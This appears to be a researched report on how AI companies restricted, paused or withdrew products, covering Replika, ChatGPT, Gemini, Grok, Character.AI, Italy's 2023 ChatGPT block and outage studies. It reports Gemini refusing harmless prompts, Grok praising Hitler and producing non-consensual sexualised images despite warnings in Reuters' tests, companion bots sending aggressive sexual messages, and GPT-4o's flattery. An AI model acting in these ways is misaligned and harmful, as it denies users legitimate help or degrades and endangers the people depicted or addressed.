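Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets users set up a chatbot as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. In early 2023 it had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). The romantic setting cost $69.99 a year, and many subscribers used it for sexual conversations.

Some people complained that the chatbots came on too strong and even became abusive, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*. On 2 February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to immediately stop processing the data of everyone in Italy. In the order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the regulator found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people even when they said they were under age. The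 Garante also cited app store reviews in which users complained of inappropriate sexual content.

At about the same time, Luka removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. The chatbots answered sexual suggestions with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, told Tong that neither the Italian order nor investors had caused the change, and that she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards. The order applied only to Italy, where Luka blocked the app altogether, but the timing suggests that it had some influence on the worldwide change.

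Users were distraught. Travis Butterworth, who had designated his chatbot, Lily Rose, as his wife, called her "a shell of her former self". Another man said the company had in effect lobotomised his Replika.

On Friday 24 March Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the January version. People who joined later could not, and Luka planned a separate app for romantic relationships. Luka could offer the rollback because it had kept the old version.

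Reports disagreed about whether the sexual content had returned. In *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Tong reported that it had, and Butterworth, who switched Lily Rose back early the next morning, confirmed it. Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* (2023) originally agreed, but the outlet corrected it on 30 March because the company said it would not support any erotic content. Luka's statement to the Garante a day later supports Tong. According to the regulator's later decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka said it had limited sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February.

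Luka loosened the restriction elsewhere after customers objected, but not in Italy, where it needed the consent of the regulator, the Garante, to operate. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions, including an age check at registration and a waiting period to stop children the app had turned away from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. Luka also agreed to offer users in Italy a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros and found that its age checks still had several deficiencies, according to datepersonale.md.

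### What researchers learned from Replika's update

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how people react when a company changes a companion they already know, using experiments and evidence of customers' reactions to the real update. The more strongly users felt that their companion had become someone else, the more they mourned it and the less they valued the new version compared with the original. In further studies, users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

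These findings help explain why Luka restored an old version instead of adding a new feature. Users would still not have recognized a more affectionate new model as the partner they had lost. Kuyda made a similar point when she wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab analysed posts from five online communities for users of AI companions. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of their paper, users' distress depended less on what the company had changed than on how they interpreted the change. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company and the model that ran it. A developer might therefore reduce the harm of a restriction without loosening it, by warning users and explaining the change.

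The Debrief describes a smaller study of 29 people who used Replika's romantic partner mode, some of whom had emotional breakdowns when the update changed their chatbot. The participants were aged 16 to 72, so at least one was a minor, which supports the Garante's concern about who was using the app.

This research is good evidence that the restriction hurt people, but it cannot show whether the restriction was a mistake, because the researchers did not measure how many children or unwilling adults it had protected.

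### ChatGPT, August 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions after the Raine family sued the company in August 2025. In September it began automatically switching sensitive conversations to other models, which angered subscribers who had selected GPT-4o. They objected that they were paying for one model and getting another, and the complaint became part of the #keep4o campaign.

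In mid-October, less than three weeks after OpenAI confirmed the switching, Sam Altman promised to relax the restrictions. He wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had new tools and could safely loosen the limits in most cases, and that age-verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December.

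The last promise, an adult mode in December, drew the most criticism. Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI missed the December date. That month Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving the main ChatGPT product (The Hans India, *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*). In early March 2026 the company postponed adult mode again, saying that it had higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

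On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from all three groups. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI shelved the plan because it was refocusing on other products. By September adult mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

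Campaigners were still complaining about the automatic switching in 2026, although OpenAI had by then made the chatbot's warmth adjustable.

OpenAI also tried to separate the people it wanted to protect from those who were complaining. In January 2026 it began predicting users' ages. Some adults it mistook for minors complained, and OpenAI let them correct the error through an outside verification company, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely*. On 18 August it launched a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. OpenAI also barred this version from suggesting that it had personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*).

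Adults can reasonably want to discuss things that a company would keep from a 13-year-old, so Elgan was too quick to take the launch as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. But age is an imperfect way to identify the people at risk. Six of the seven people in the lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 were adults. Common Sense Media also tested the new version for teenagers and found that its guardrails did not work as promised, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

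### Why companies hear more from those who lose something

Users notice when a restriction removes something they had. Bing's users saw their conversations stop, and Butterworth noticed within a few messages that Lily Rose had changed. They could post screenshots, cancel subscriptions and find others with the same complaint. The people a restriction protects, such as a teenager who never receives a harmful answer, usually don't know it, so they have no evidence to share and no reason to thank the company.

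Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and a new restriction annoys a million of them but prevents a serious crisis for a thousand. If only 1 in 1,000 of the annoyed users complains publicly, the company receives a thousand complaints and probably no praise. It would receive the same complaints if the restriction protected nobody, so it can't tell from the number of complaints how much benefit would be lost by loosening the restriction.

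When people at risk do complain, they tend to do so before a restriction and stop once it works. Some Replika users had complained about aggressive sexual messages while the chatbots were still sending them. After Luka removed the feature, the users with reason to complain were the ones who missed it.

Others can speak for the people at risk, as the Garante did in Italy and Raine's parents did in court. OpenAI's staff and advisers opposed adult mode before anyone had used it. Restrictions probably last longer where those who speak for the people at risk have power over the decision. Luka's 250,000 subscribers could cancel, but they had no influence over the Garante.

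### Telling correction from capitulation

A company may loosen a restriction after complaints because the complaints showed that it was too broad, because engineers had found a better safeguard in the meantime, or because the company was afraid of losing money. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

If a restriction was too broad, the company should be able to show that the restriction blocked many harmless conversations and that loosening it did not bring the harm back. If the company had found a better safeguard, that safeguard should have been working and have passed a test before the company set a date for loosening. In both cases the company should loosen the restriction first for the people least at risk and tighten it again if the harm returns, whereas a company worried about revenue would start with its most valuable or angriest customers.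 The most direct evidence of why the company loosened the restriction would be internal records of cancellations and of what managers discussed in the days before the decision.

Of the three cases, Bing Chat's comes closest to a correction. Microsoft raised the caps in small steps after its engineers had fixed one cause of the problems, and the original cap on conversation length was far below the point where problems had appeared. The preview was free, so Microsoft had no subscriptions to lose, although it did want people to use its search engine. The first increase is the hardest to defend on safety grounds, because it came after only five days and Microsoft said it was doing what users wanted, but one extra turn could hardly have done much damage.

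Luka's decision to bring back sexual conversations looks much more like giving in to users. By the end of March it required new users to enter a date of birth showing that they were at least 18. But it offered sexual conversations to people who had registered before February, when the app had no age check, rather than to those who had passed the new one. The better safeguard therefore doesn't justify the decision. Many of the earlier users had paid by card, which is some evidence of age, but a teenager can use a parent's card.

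Revenue was at stake too. If all 250,000 subscribers paid the annual price, they brought in about $17.5 million a year, or nearly $1.5 million a month. Replika's total revenue was around $2 million a month, according to Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had emphasised sexual roleplay after realising it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured customers with promises of sex. Without figures for cancellations in February and March, nobody outside the company can say how much the money mattered.

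Luka's defenders could fairly call the decision a compromise. Luka made amends to the users it had hurt without warning but kept the restriction for new ones, so the number of users with access to sexual content should have fallen over time. Companies can also have financial reasons to restrict such content. Many large investors avoid anything close to pornography, as Tong notes, and OpenAI's investors were among those who objected to adult mode.

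Altman apparently committed OpenAI to loosening its restriction on erotica before the company knew whether it could do so safely, although he presented the promise as a correction. He set a date for the change in October 2025, but OpenAI did not begin predicting users' ages until January 2026. The company had been studying users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT since at least May 2025, but it did not decide until March 2026 that it needed research on emotional attachment before going ahead.

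OpenAI could still change its mind fairly easily because it had not launched adult mode. Some customers were disappointed, but none had formed a relationship through the feature, whereas Butterworth had spent three years with Lily Rose. Luka removed sexual roleplay after people had built relationships around it, and restored it for existing users after only seven weeks.

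## Features switched off while the product stays: Gemini, Grok and Character.AI

When Luka removed sexual roleplay from Replika, it kept the rest of the product running. Companies usually correct established products this way because users lose much less than they would if the whole product were withdrawn. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok in July 2025 and again in January 2026, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. The results depended on how cleanly each company could separate the faulty part from the rest.

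### Gemini's images of people, February 2024 to February 2025

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that users soon shared pictures that gave historical figures the wrong race, and that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google paused the generation of images of people but kept Gemini's other functions available. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* quotes a spokesman promising an improved version "soon".

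In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

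Gemini's image feature ran on Imagen 2, a separate model from the language model that generated its text answers, so Google could turn off image generation without affecting those answers. Google had no earlier version of the feature worth restoring, so it had to build a better one.

Raghavan said that Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. On 26 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped it would return within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Six months later, in late August, Google began offering images of people again with a new model, Imagen 3, first to paying customers who used Gemini in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists better evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system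 fail. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any depictions of minors.

Free users received Imagen 3 that October but could not use it to draw people. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that this required a subscription at $19.99 a month. The feature first reached some free accounts in February 2025, a year after the pause.

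Google could miss Hassabis's target without much harm because customers still had the rest of Gemini, and anyone who needed pictures of people could use a rival such as ChatGPT. Google's reasons for restoring the feature to subscribers first are less clear, because starting with a small group is sensible caution but choosing subscribers also helps sell subscriptions.

### Grok's instructions, July 2025

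Grok is both a private chatbot and an account on the social network X that replies to people in public. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code that prepares requests for the public account. The next day the account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the account's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's engineers ran ablations, tests that remove one element at a time to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to three instructions: not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok had followed them by echoing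 extremist posts in the same thread.

xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. The account was posting again within days. Private conversations with Grok had continued throughout, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported.

Leaving private chat open made sense if the fault lay only in the public account's instructions. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). But on 12 July Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that he had spent hours trying to use the system prompt to steer Grok between political extremes. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative quotes him, and hoped the next model would be better. Talia Ringer,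 a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had also thought a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the behaviour started with the update. Ringer, who suspected an early release of Grok 4, also spoke before xAI published its findings. But an instruction to match a post's tone does not itself contain praise of Hitler. How far a model goes in following such an instruction depends on its training, which xAI's correction did not change.

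Governments had little influence on the fix, which xAI made within days. Turkey blocked Grok for insulting its president. According to IT-Online, the European Commission asked X on 19 September for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts. xAI had removed the instructions more than two months earlier.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, Newswav reported. Many used it to make women and children appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini.

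Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, including 101 images of children. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, with a sampling error of roughly a fifth in either direction. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of these images may fall outside legal definitions of child abuse material.

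xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, arguing that it could hold them accountable for abuse. This reduced the number of images but left subscribers free to continue. On 14 January, 16 days after the feature appeared, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also stopped users from generating such images through Grok on X in countries where they were illegal, according to the statement quoted by DW.

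xAI had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How complete the limits were

The restrictions stopped most of these images from appearing publicly. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could continue making the images in private.

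The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested what Grok would still generate. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the subject was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43. With so few requests, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

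ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so it was technically possible to prevent these images at the time. Because the reporters did not ask for full nudity, their results cannot show how well xAI blocked it.

Months later, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to WIRED's report as quoted by Social Media Today. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The review shows that the problem outlasted the January announcement, but it cannot measure how often Grok complied with requests for such content.

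### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok over the images, on the weekend of 10 January (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). The Philippines followed. *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (ContentAsia, 2026) reported on 26 January that all three had restored access after X agreed to safety measures. But an Indonesian official announced his country's conditional restoration only on 1 February (AFP, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026).

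The blocks lasted about three weeks at most and were lifted largely because of promises X made. Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok in late January, although its reporters were in Britain and the United States and may have faced different limits from users in Asia.

Other authorities investigated without blocking anything. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January and three days later called the new limits "a welcome development". California's attorney general ordered X and xAI on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and an official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

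The investigations moved far more slowly than the changes to the product. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. Its case was still open in October, when it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European case was also unresolved in December.

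European law already required X to assess such risks in advance. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that regulators should enforce that duty vigorously, and doubts that new rules are the best answer, such as the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect that week. The case for enforcement is strong here because an assessment before 29 December could have prevented the images, while every later measure came after people had seen them.

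### Character.AI's under-18 users, November 2025

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. That December the company introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It cited questions from regulators and the press about how such conversations affect teenagers even when content filters work.

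Character.AI phased in the ban, starting with a limit of two hours of chat a day for teenagers. They kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with characters. As the ban took effect, the company launched Stories, which replaces open-ended private chat with interactive fiction. The user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot develops.

Character.AI combined its own age-prediction model with outside verification services such as Persona to find minors who had registered as adults. Blocked users can regain access when they turn 18, or sooner if the company mistook an adult for a minor.

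The ban's effect on teenagers is hard to measure from the company's own data, which doesn't count a 15-year-old who passes as an adult as a minor or include one who moves to another companion app. A fall in teenage chat on Character.AI could therefore mean that the ban worked, that teenagers evaded it, or that they moved to an app with weaker safeguards. The company removed the feature within four weeks of deciding to, but the ban came more than a year after Garcia's lawsuit, so deciding to remove a feature may take a company far longer than removing it.

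### What makes a narrow removal possible

| Case | What the company removed | Time to act | Time off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2024 | Images of people | About 3 weeks from launch | 6 months for subscribers, a year for free users |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions, and public replies during the repair | 16 hours from the update | Days for the replies; no planned return for the instructions |
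| Grok, January 2026 | Editing of real people into revealing clothing on X | 10 days to the first limit, 16 to the second | No planned return |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Over a year from the first lawsuit, then 27 days | Until the user is 18 |

Google could switch off a single Gemini feature, the generation of images of people. This blocked harmless pictures too, such as those of footballers, but the software did not have to identify which pictures were offensive. In January 2026 xAI tried to keep photo editing in Grok and block only abusive edits. Grok then had to classify whether a person was real and how revealing an outfit was, and users could get round the limits with a different garment or a different app. Switching off all editing of photographs of people, everywhere, would have blocked more harmless uses but left fewer gaps.

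In July 2025 xAI could change a setting outside the weights. This was the most precise of the four corrections, because deleting a few lines removed almost nothing useful. Character.AI instead barred teenagers from a feature it considered unsuitable for them. It did not have to repair the model, but adults kept using the feature, including some who might be just as vulnerable.

A fault in the whole model, such as GPT-4o's flattery or a tendency to deceive, may not be confined to a feature that the developer can switch off. Restrictions could reduce the harm while the developer retrained the model, but the faulty model would stay in use unless the developer withdrew it or restored an older version without the fault.

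Switching off one feature can make a general fault in the model harder to notice, because complaints fall once the most visible symptom is gone and the company has less reason to look further. Before assuming a fault is limited to one feature, a developer should test the same model through its other features and with other instructions, much as Reuters and WIRED kept testing Grok after X announced its limits.

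Engineers could also lose some of the separation between text and image generation that helped Google. If the same weights produced both, Google could still block requests for images of people, but retraining the model to draw people properly might also change its written answers.

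## Sudden loss of access: Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT and later outages

When Google and xAI switched off single features, people kept the rest of the product. In spring 2023, people in Italy lost ChatGPT altogether for four weeks, and outages have since cut users off from ChatGPT and Claude for hours at a time. These losses work as natural experiments because users did not choose when to stop. Researchers can compare their behavior with that of people who kept access, or with behavior on ordinary days.

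### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI paused ChatGPT after finding a security fault that had exposed users' chat histories and personal information to other users, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Ten days later the Garante, the Italian regulator that had acted against Replika in February, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, according to the regulator's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales.

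OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March and told the Italian regulator, the Garante, that it was willing to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them, according to its press release *ChatGPT*. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, after adding an age check to exclude children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

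Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. They could also still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) also lists Google's chatbot Bard as an alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues' account suggests that Italians could not use it, because Google did not launch it in Europe until July.

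### Italian programmers' output

Programmers are easy to study because GitHub records the time of every public change to their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky first analysed the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which their 2024 paper replaced. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for longer. All three papers compare the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries.

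| Study | Programmers, all countries | Compared with | Time after the block | Change in Italian output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days, then 3 more | Releases down about 50% among users who listed an organisation, then no clear change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No clear change overall |
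| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Contributions down 6.4% |

The 50 per cent fall was from a low base. On a typical day, only about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, meaning a finished version of a program that other people can install. The block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. There was no clear fall in three broader measures of the same users' activity, or in releases by users who listed no organisation.

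In their larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that programmers closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements). But those with newer accounts became more productive. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to find and fix, but accept that it may only have distracted them. Either explanation may have applied only to the models of the time.

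Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, who lost the most output. The length of the studies cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found that overall output had already fallen by about 8 per cent in the first week. The choice of measure may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each person did. A programmer who worked every day but made fewer changes would therefore look less productive only in Bonabi and colleagues' study.

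The average Italian in Bonabi and colleagues' data made about six contributions a week, so a fall of 6.4 per cent meant roughly one fewer every two and a half weeks. Output returned to normal after the block. The fall almost disappeared in the third week but was back at 7 per cent in the fourth, so the weekly figures do not show steady adjustment, though they are too imprecise to rule it out.

Some people evidently kept using ChatGPT. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped in the days after the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that setting up these tools might have caused the brief drop in releases. In their later paper, they treat the measured effects as a lower bound because people who got round the block had not lost access. But many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so office workers probably had fewer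 ways round the block than independent programmers.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They classed firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT could help with many of their tasks. During the block, the exposed Italian firms lost about 9 per cent in value compared with their European counterparts, after allowing for the same difference among less exposed firms. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

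Lost work cannot explain a 9 per cent gap. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 per cent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. More than half of the gap came from gains in other countries, where exposed firms outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7 per cent. The Italian firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues think may reflect lasting worry about regulation. The gap is therefore better evidence of investors' fears than of companies' dependence on ChatGPT that April.

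The evidence from financial analysts is more direct. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company affected both groups. The Italian group's likelihood of issuing a forecast in a given month fell by 10.9 per cent relative to the foreign group's. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate and that analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had shown more of these signs, which makes coincidence less likely.

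### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are much shorter than Italy's block, but they happen often enough for researchers to compare many of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao examined eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Share trading fell roughly 10 per cent below normal, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Trading fell more for companies that had published news that day, and more among professional investors than among the public.

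Ten per cent is surprisingly high for a product less than a year old, and the estimate comes from only eight outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a smaller effect among individual investors, whose trading fell by 5.6 per cent during ChatGPT outages. The result held on days without company news or major economic announcements. The two estimates are hard to compare because they cover different investors.

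Outages also changed which trades people made. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes how individual investors began to trade in line with an AI's reading of the news soon after ChatGPT's release, and did so less during outages. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that share prices took longer to absorb information during outages. The same paper argues that widespread use of AI can lead investors to make the same mistakes together, so less trading during an outage is not necessarily a loss.

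### New programs stall while existing ones keep running

The most detailed evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from automated cryptocurrency trading. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 AI and computing providers. Between January 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers for an hour to a day, and OpenAI had 175. Wu compared the dates of these disruptions with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which traders install small programs that buy and sell automatically.

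On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. Two days later it was 66 per cent, probably because work interrupted at an early stage would have been ready by then. Three days after the outage it appeared to rebound to 123 per cent, though that rise could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31 per cent, so some of the work was only delayed.

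Programs already in service traded at 99 per cent of their normal rate during outages. They did not need a language model, which takes seconds to answer, but trades must be ready in milliseconds. The same traders also released other kinds of program at close to the usual rate. Wu takes this as evidence that AI outages, rather than a wider disturbance, delayed the release of new trading programs.

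How hard a model is to withdraw depends on how companies use it, as well as how much they use it. A company that used AI to write its software can keep running that software after the model is withdrawn, though its future work slows down. If a company's product sends every customer's question to the model, the product stops working immediately.

### What people can do without the help

An outage also shows whether people have learned from an AI assistant or only relied on it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) of customer-support agents who had used an assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it.

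Students can fare worse than the support agents when they lose access. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but in an exam without help they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The support agents may have fared better because they had to hold each conversation themselves, whereas a student could copy the answer.

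The evidence is less settled for programmers. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports concern that heavy reliance erodes critical thinking, especially among beginners. Bonabi and colleagues are more optimistic, because they found that Italians took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the block. That result is statistically weak, and people who use a new language with ChatGPT's help may not be able to use it alone.

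The alternatives to AI can also deteriorate, even if individuals keep their skills. The review notes that programmers' traditional sources of help have become less active as people turn to AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite evidence that ChatGPT reduced the use of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Someone who lost AI help in April 2023 could still expect a busy community there, but might wait longer for an answer today.

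### Whether the effect is growing

Studies of short losses of access mostly measure inconvenience. During a two-hour outage, an investor can wait and a programmer can do something else. If the loss lasted a year, people might find good replacements and recover, or they might run out of work they could postpone. An order with no known end, such as Italy's or the one behind the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026, gives users more reason to prepare for a long loss. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that natural experiments often lack detailed data on how well people perform individual tasks.

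Comparisons across years are also unreliable, because the studies measured different work by different people. Comparing the 6.4 per cent fall in GitHub contributions in 2023 with the one-third fall in new trading programs in 2025 and 2026 would suggest that dependence has grown fivefold. Starting instead from the 50 per cent fall in software releases in 2023 would suggest that it has shrunk.

Wu makes the fairest comparison, using the same measure for January to October in both 2025 and 2026. Relative to normal, releases on outage days were 5 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2025, but the true difference could be anything from 47 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher. The result is therefore compatible with a large increase or decrease in dependence. None of these studies shows the effect growing over time.

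The total disruption could still have grown. Wu counted 69 trading addresses that released programs of any kind in the first quarter of 2025 and 241 in the third quarter of 2026, so an outage that delayed the same share of them would delay more work.

A stable effect could also hide growing dependence on AI in general, if switching to a rival has become easier. Wu's data cannot show whether traders switched. A better test would be a day when the rivals failed too, such as Thursday 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). If much more work stopped that day than when only one company's models fail, people depend more on having some capable model than on any particular one.

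## Scheduled retirements and the work of replacing a model in business software

When a provider retires a model, every company that built software on it has to move to another model by a fixed date. The company can't wait for the model to come back, as it could if ChatGPT or Claude went down for a few hours. Scheduled retirements show how much work changing models takes even when customers have had warning and nothing has gone wrong.

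### What a company has to redo

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles about 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The model receives a question and a set of documents. It must answer in a fixed format, using only those documents, or reply that it cannot answer. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes how the company chose a successor.

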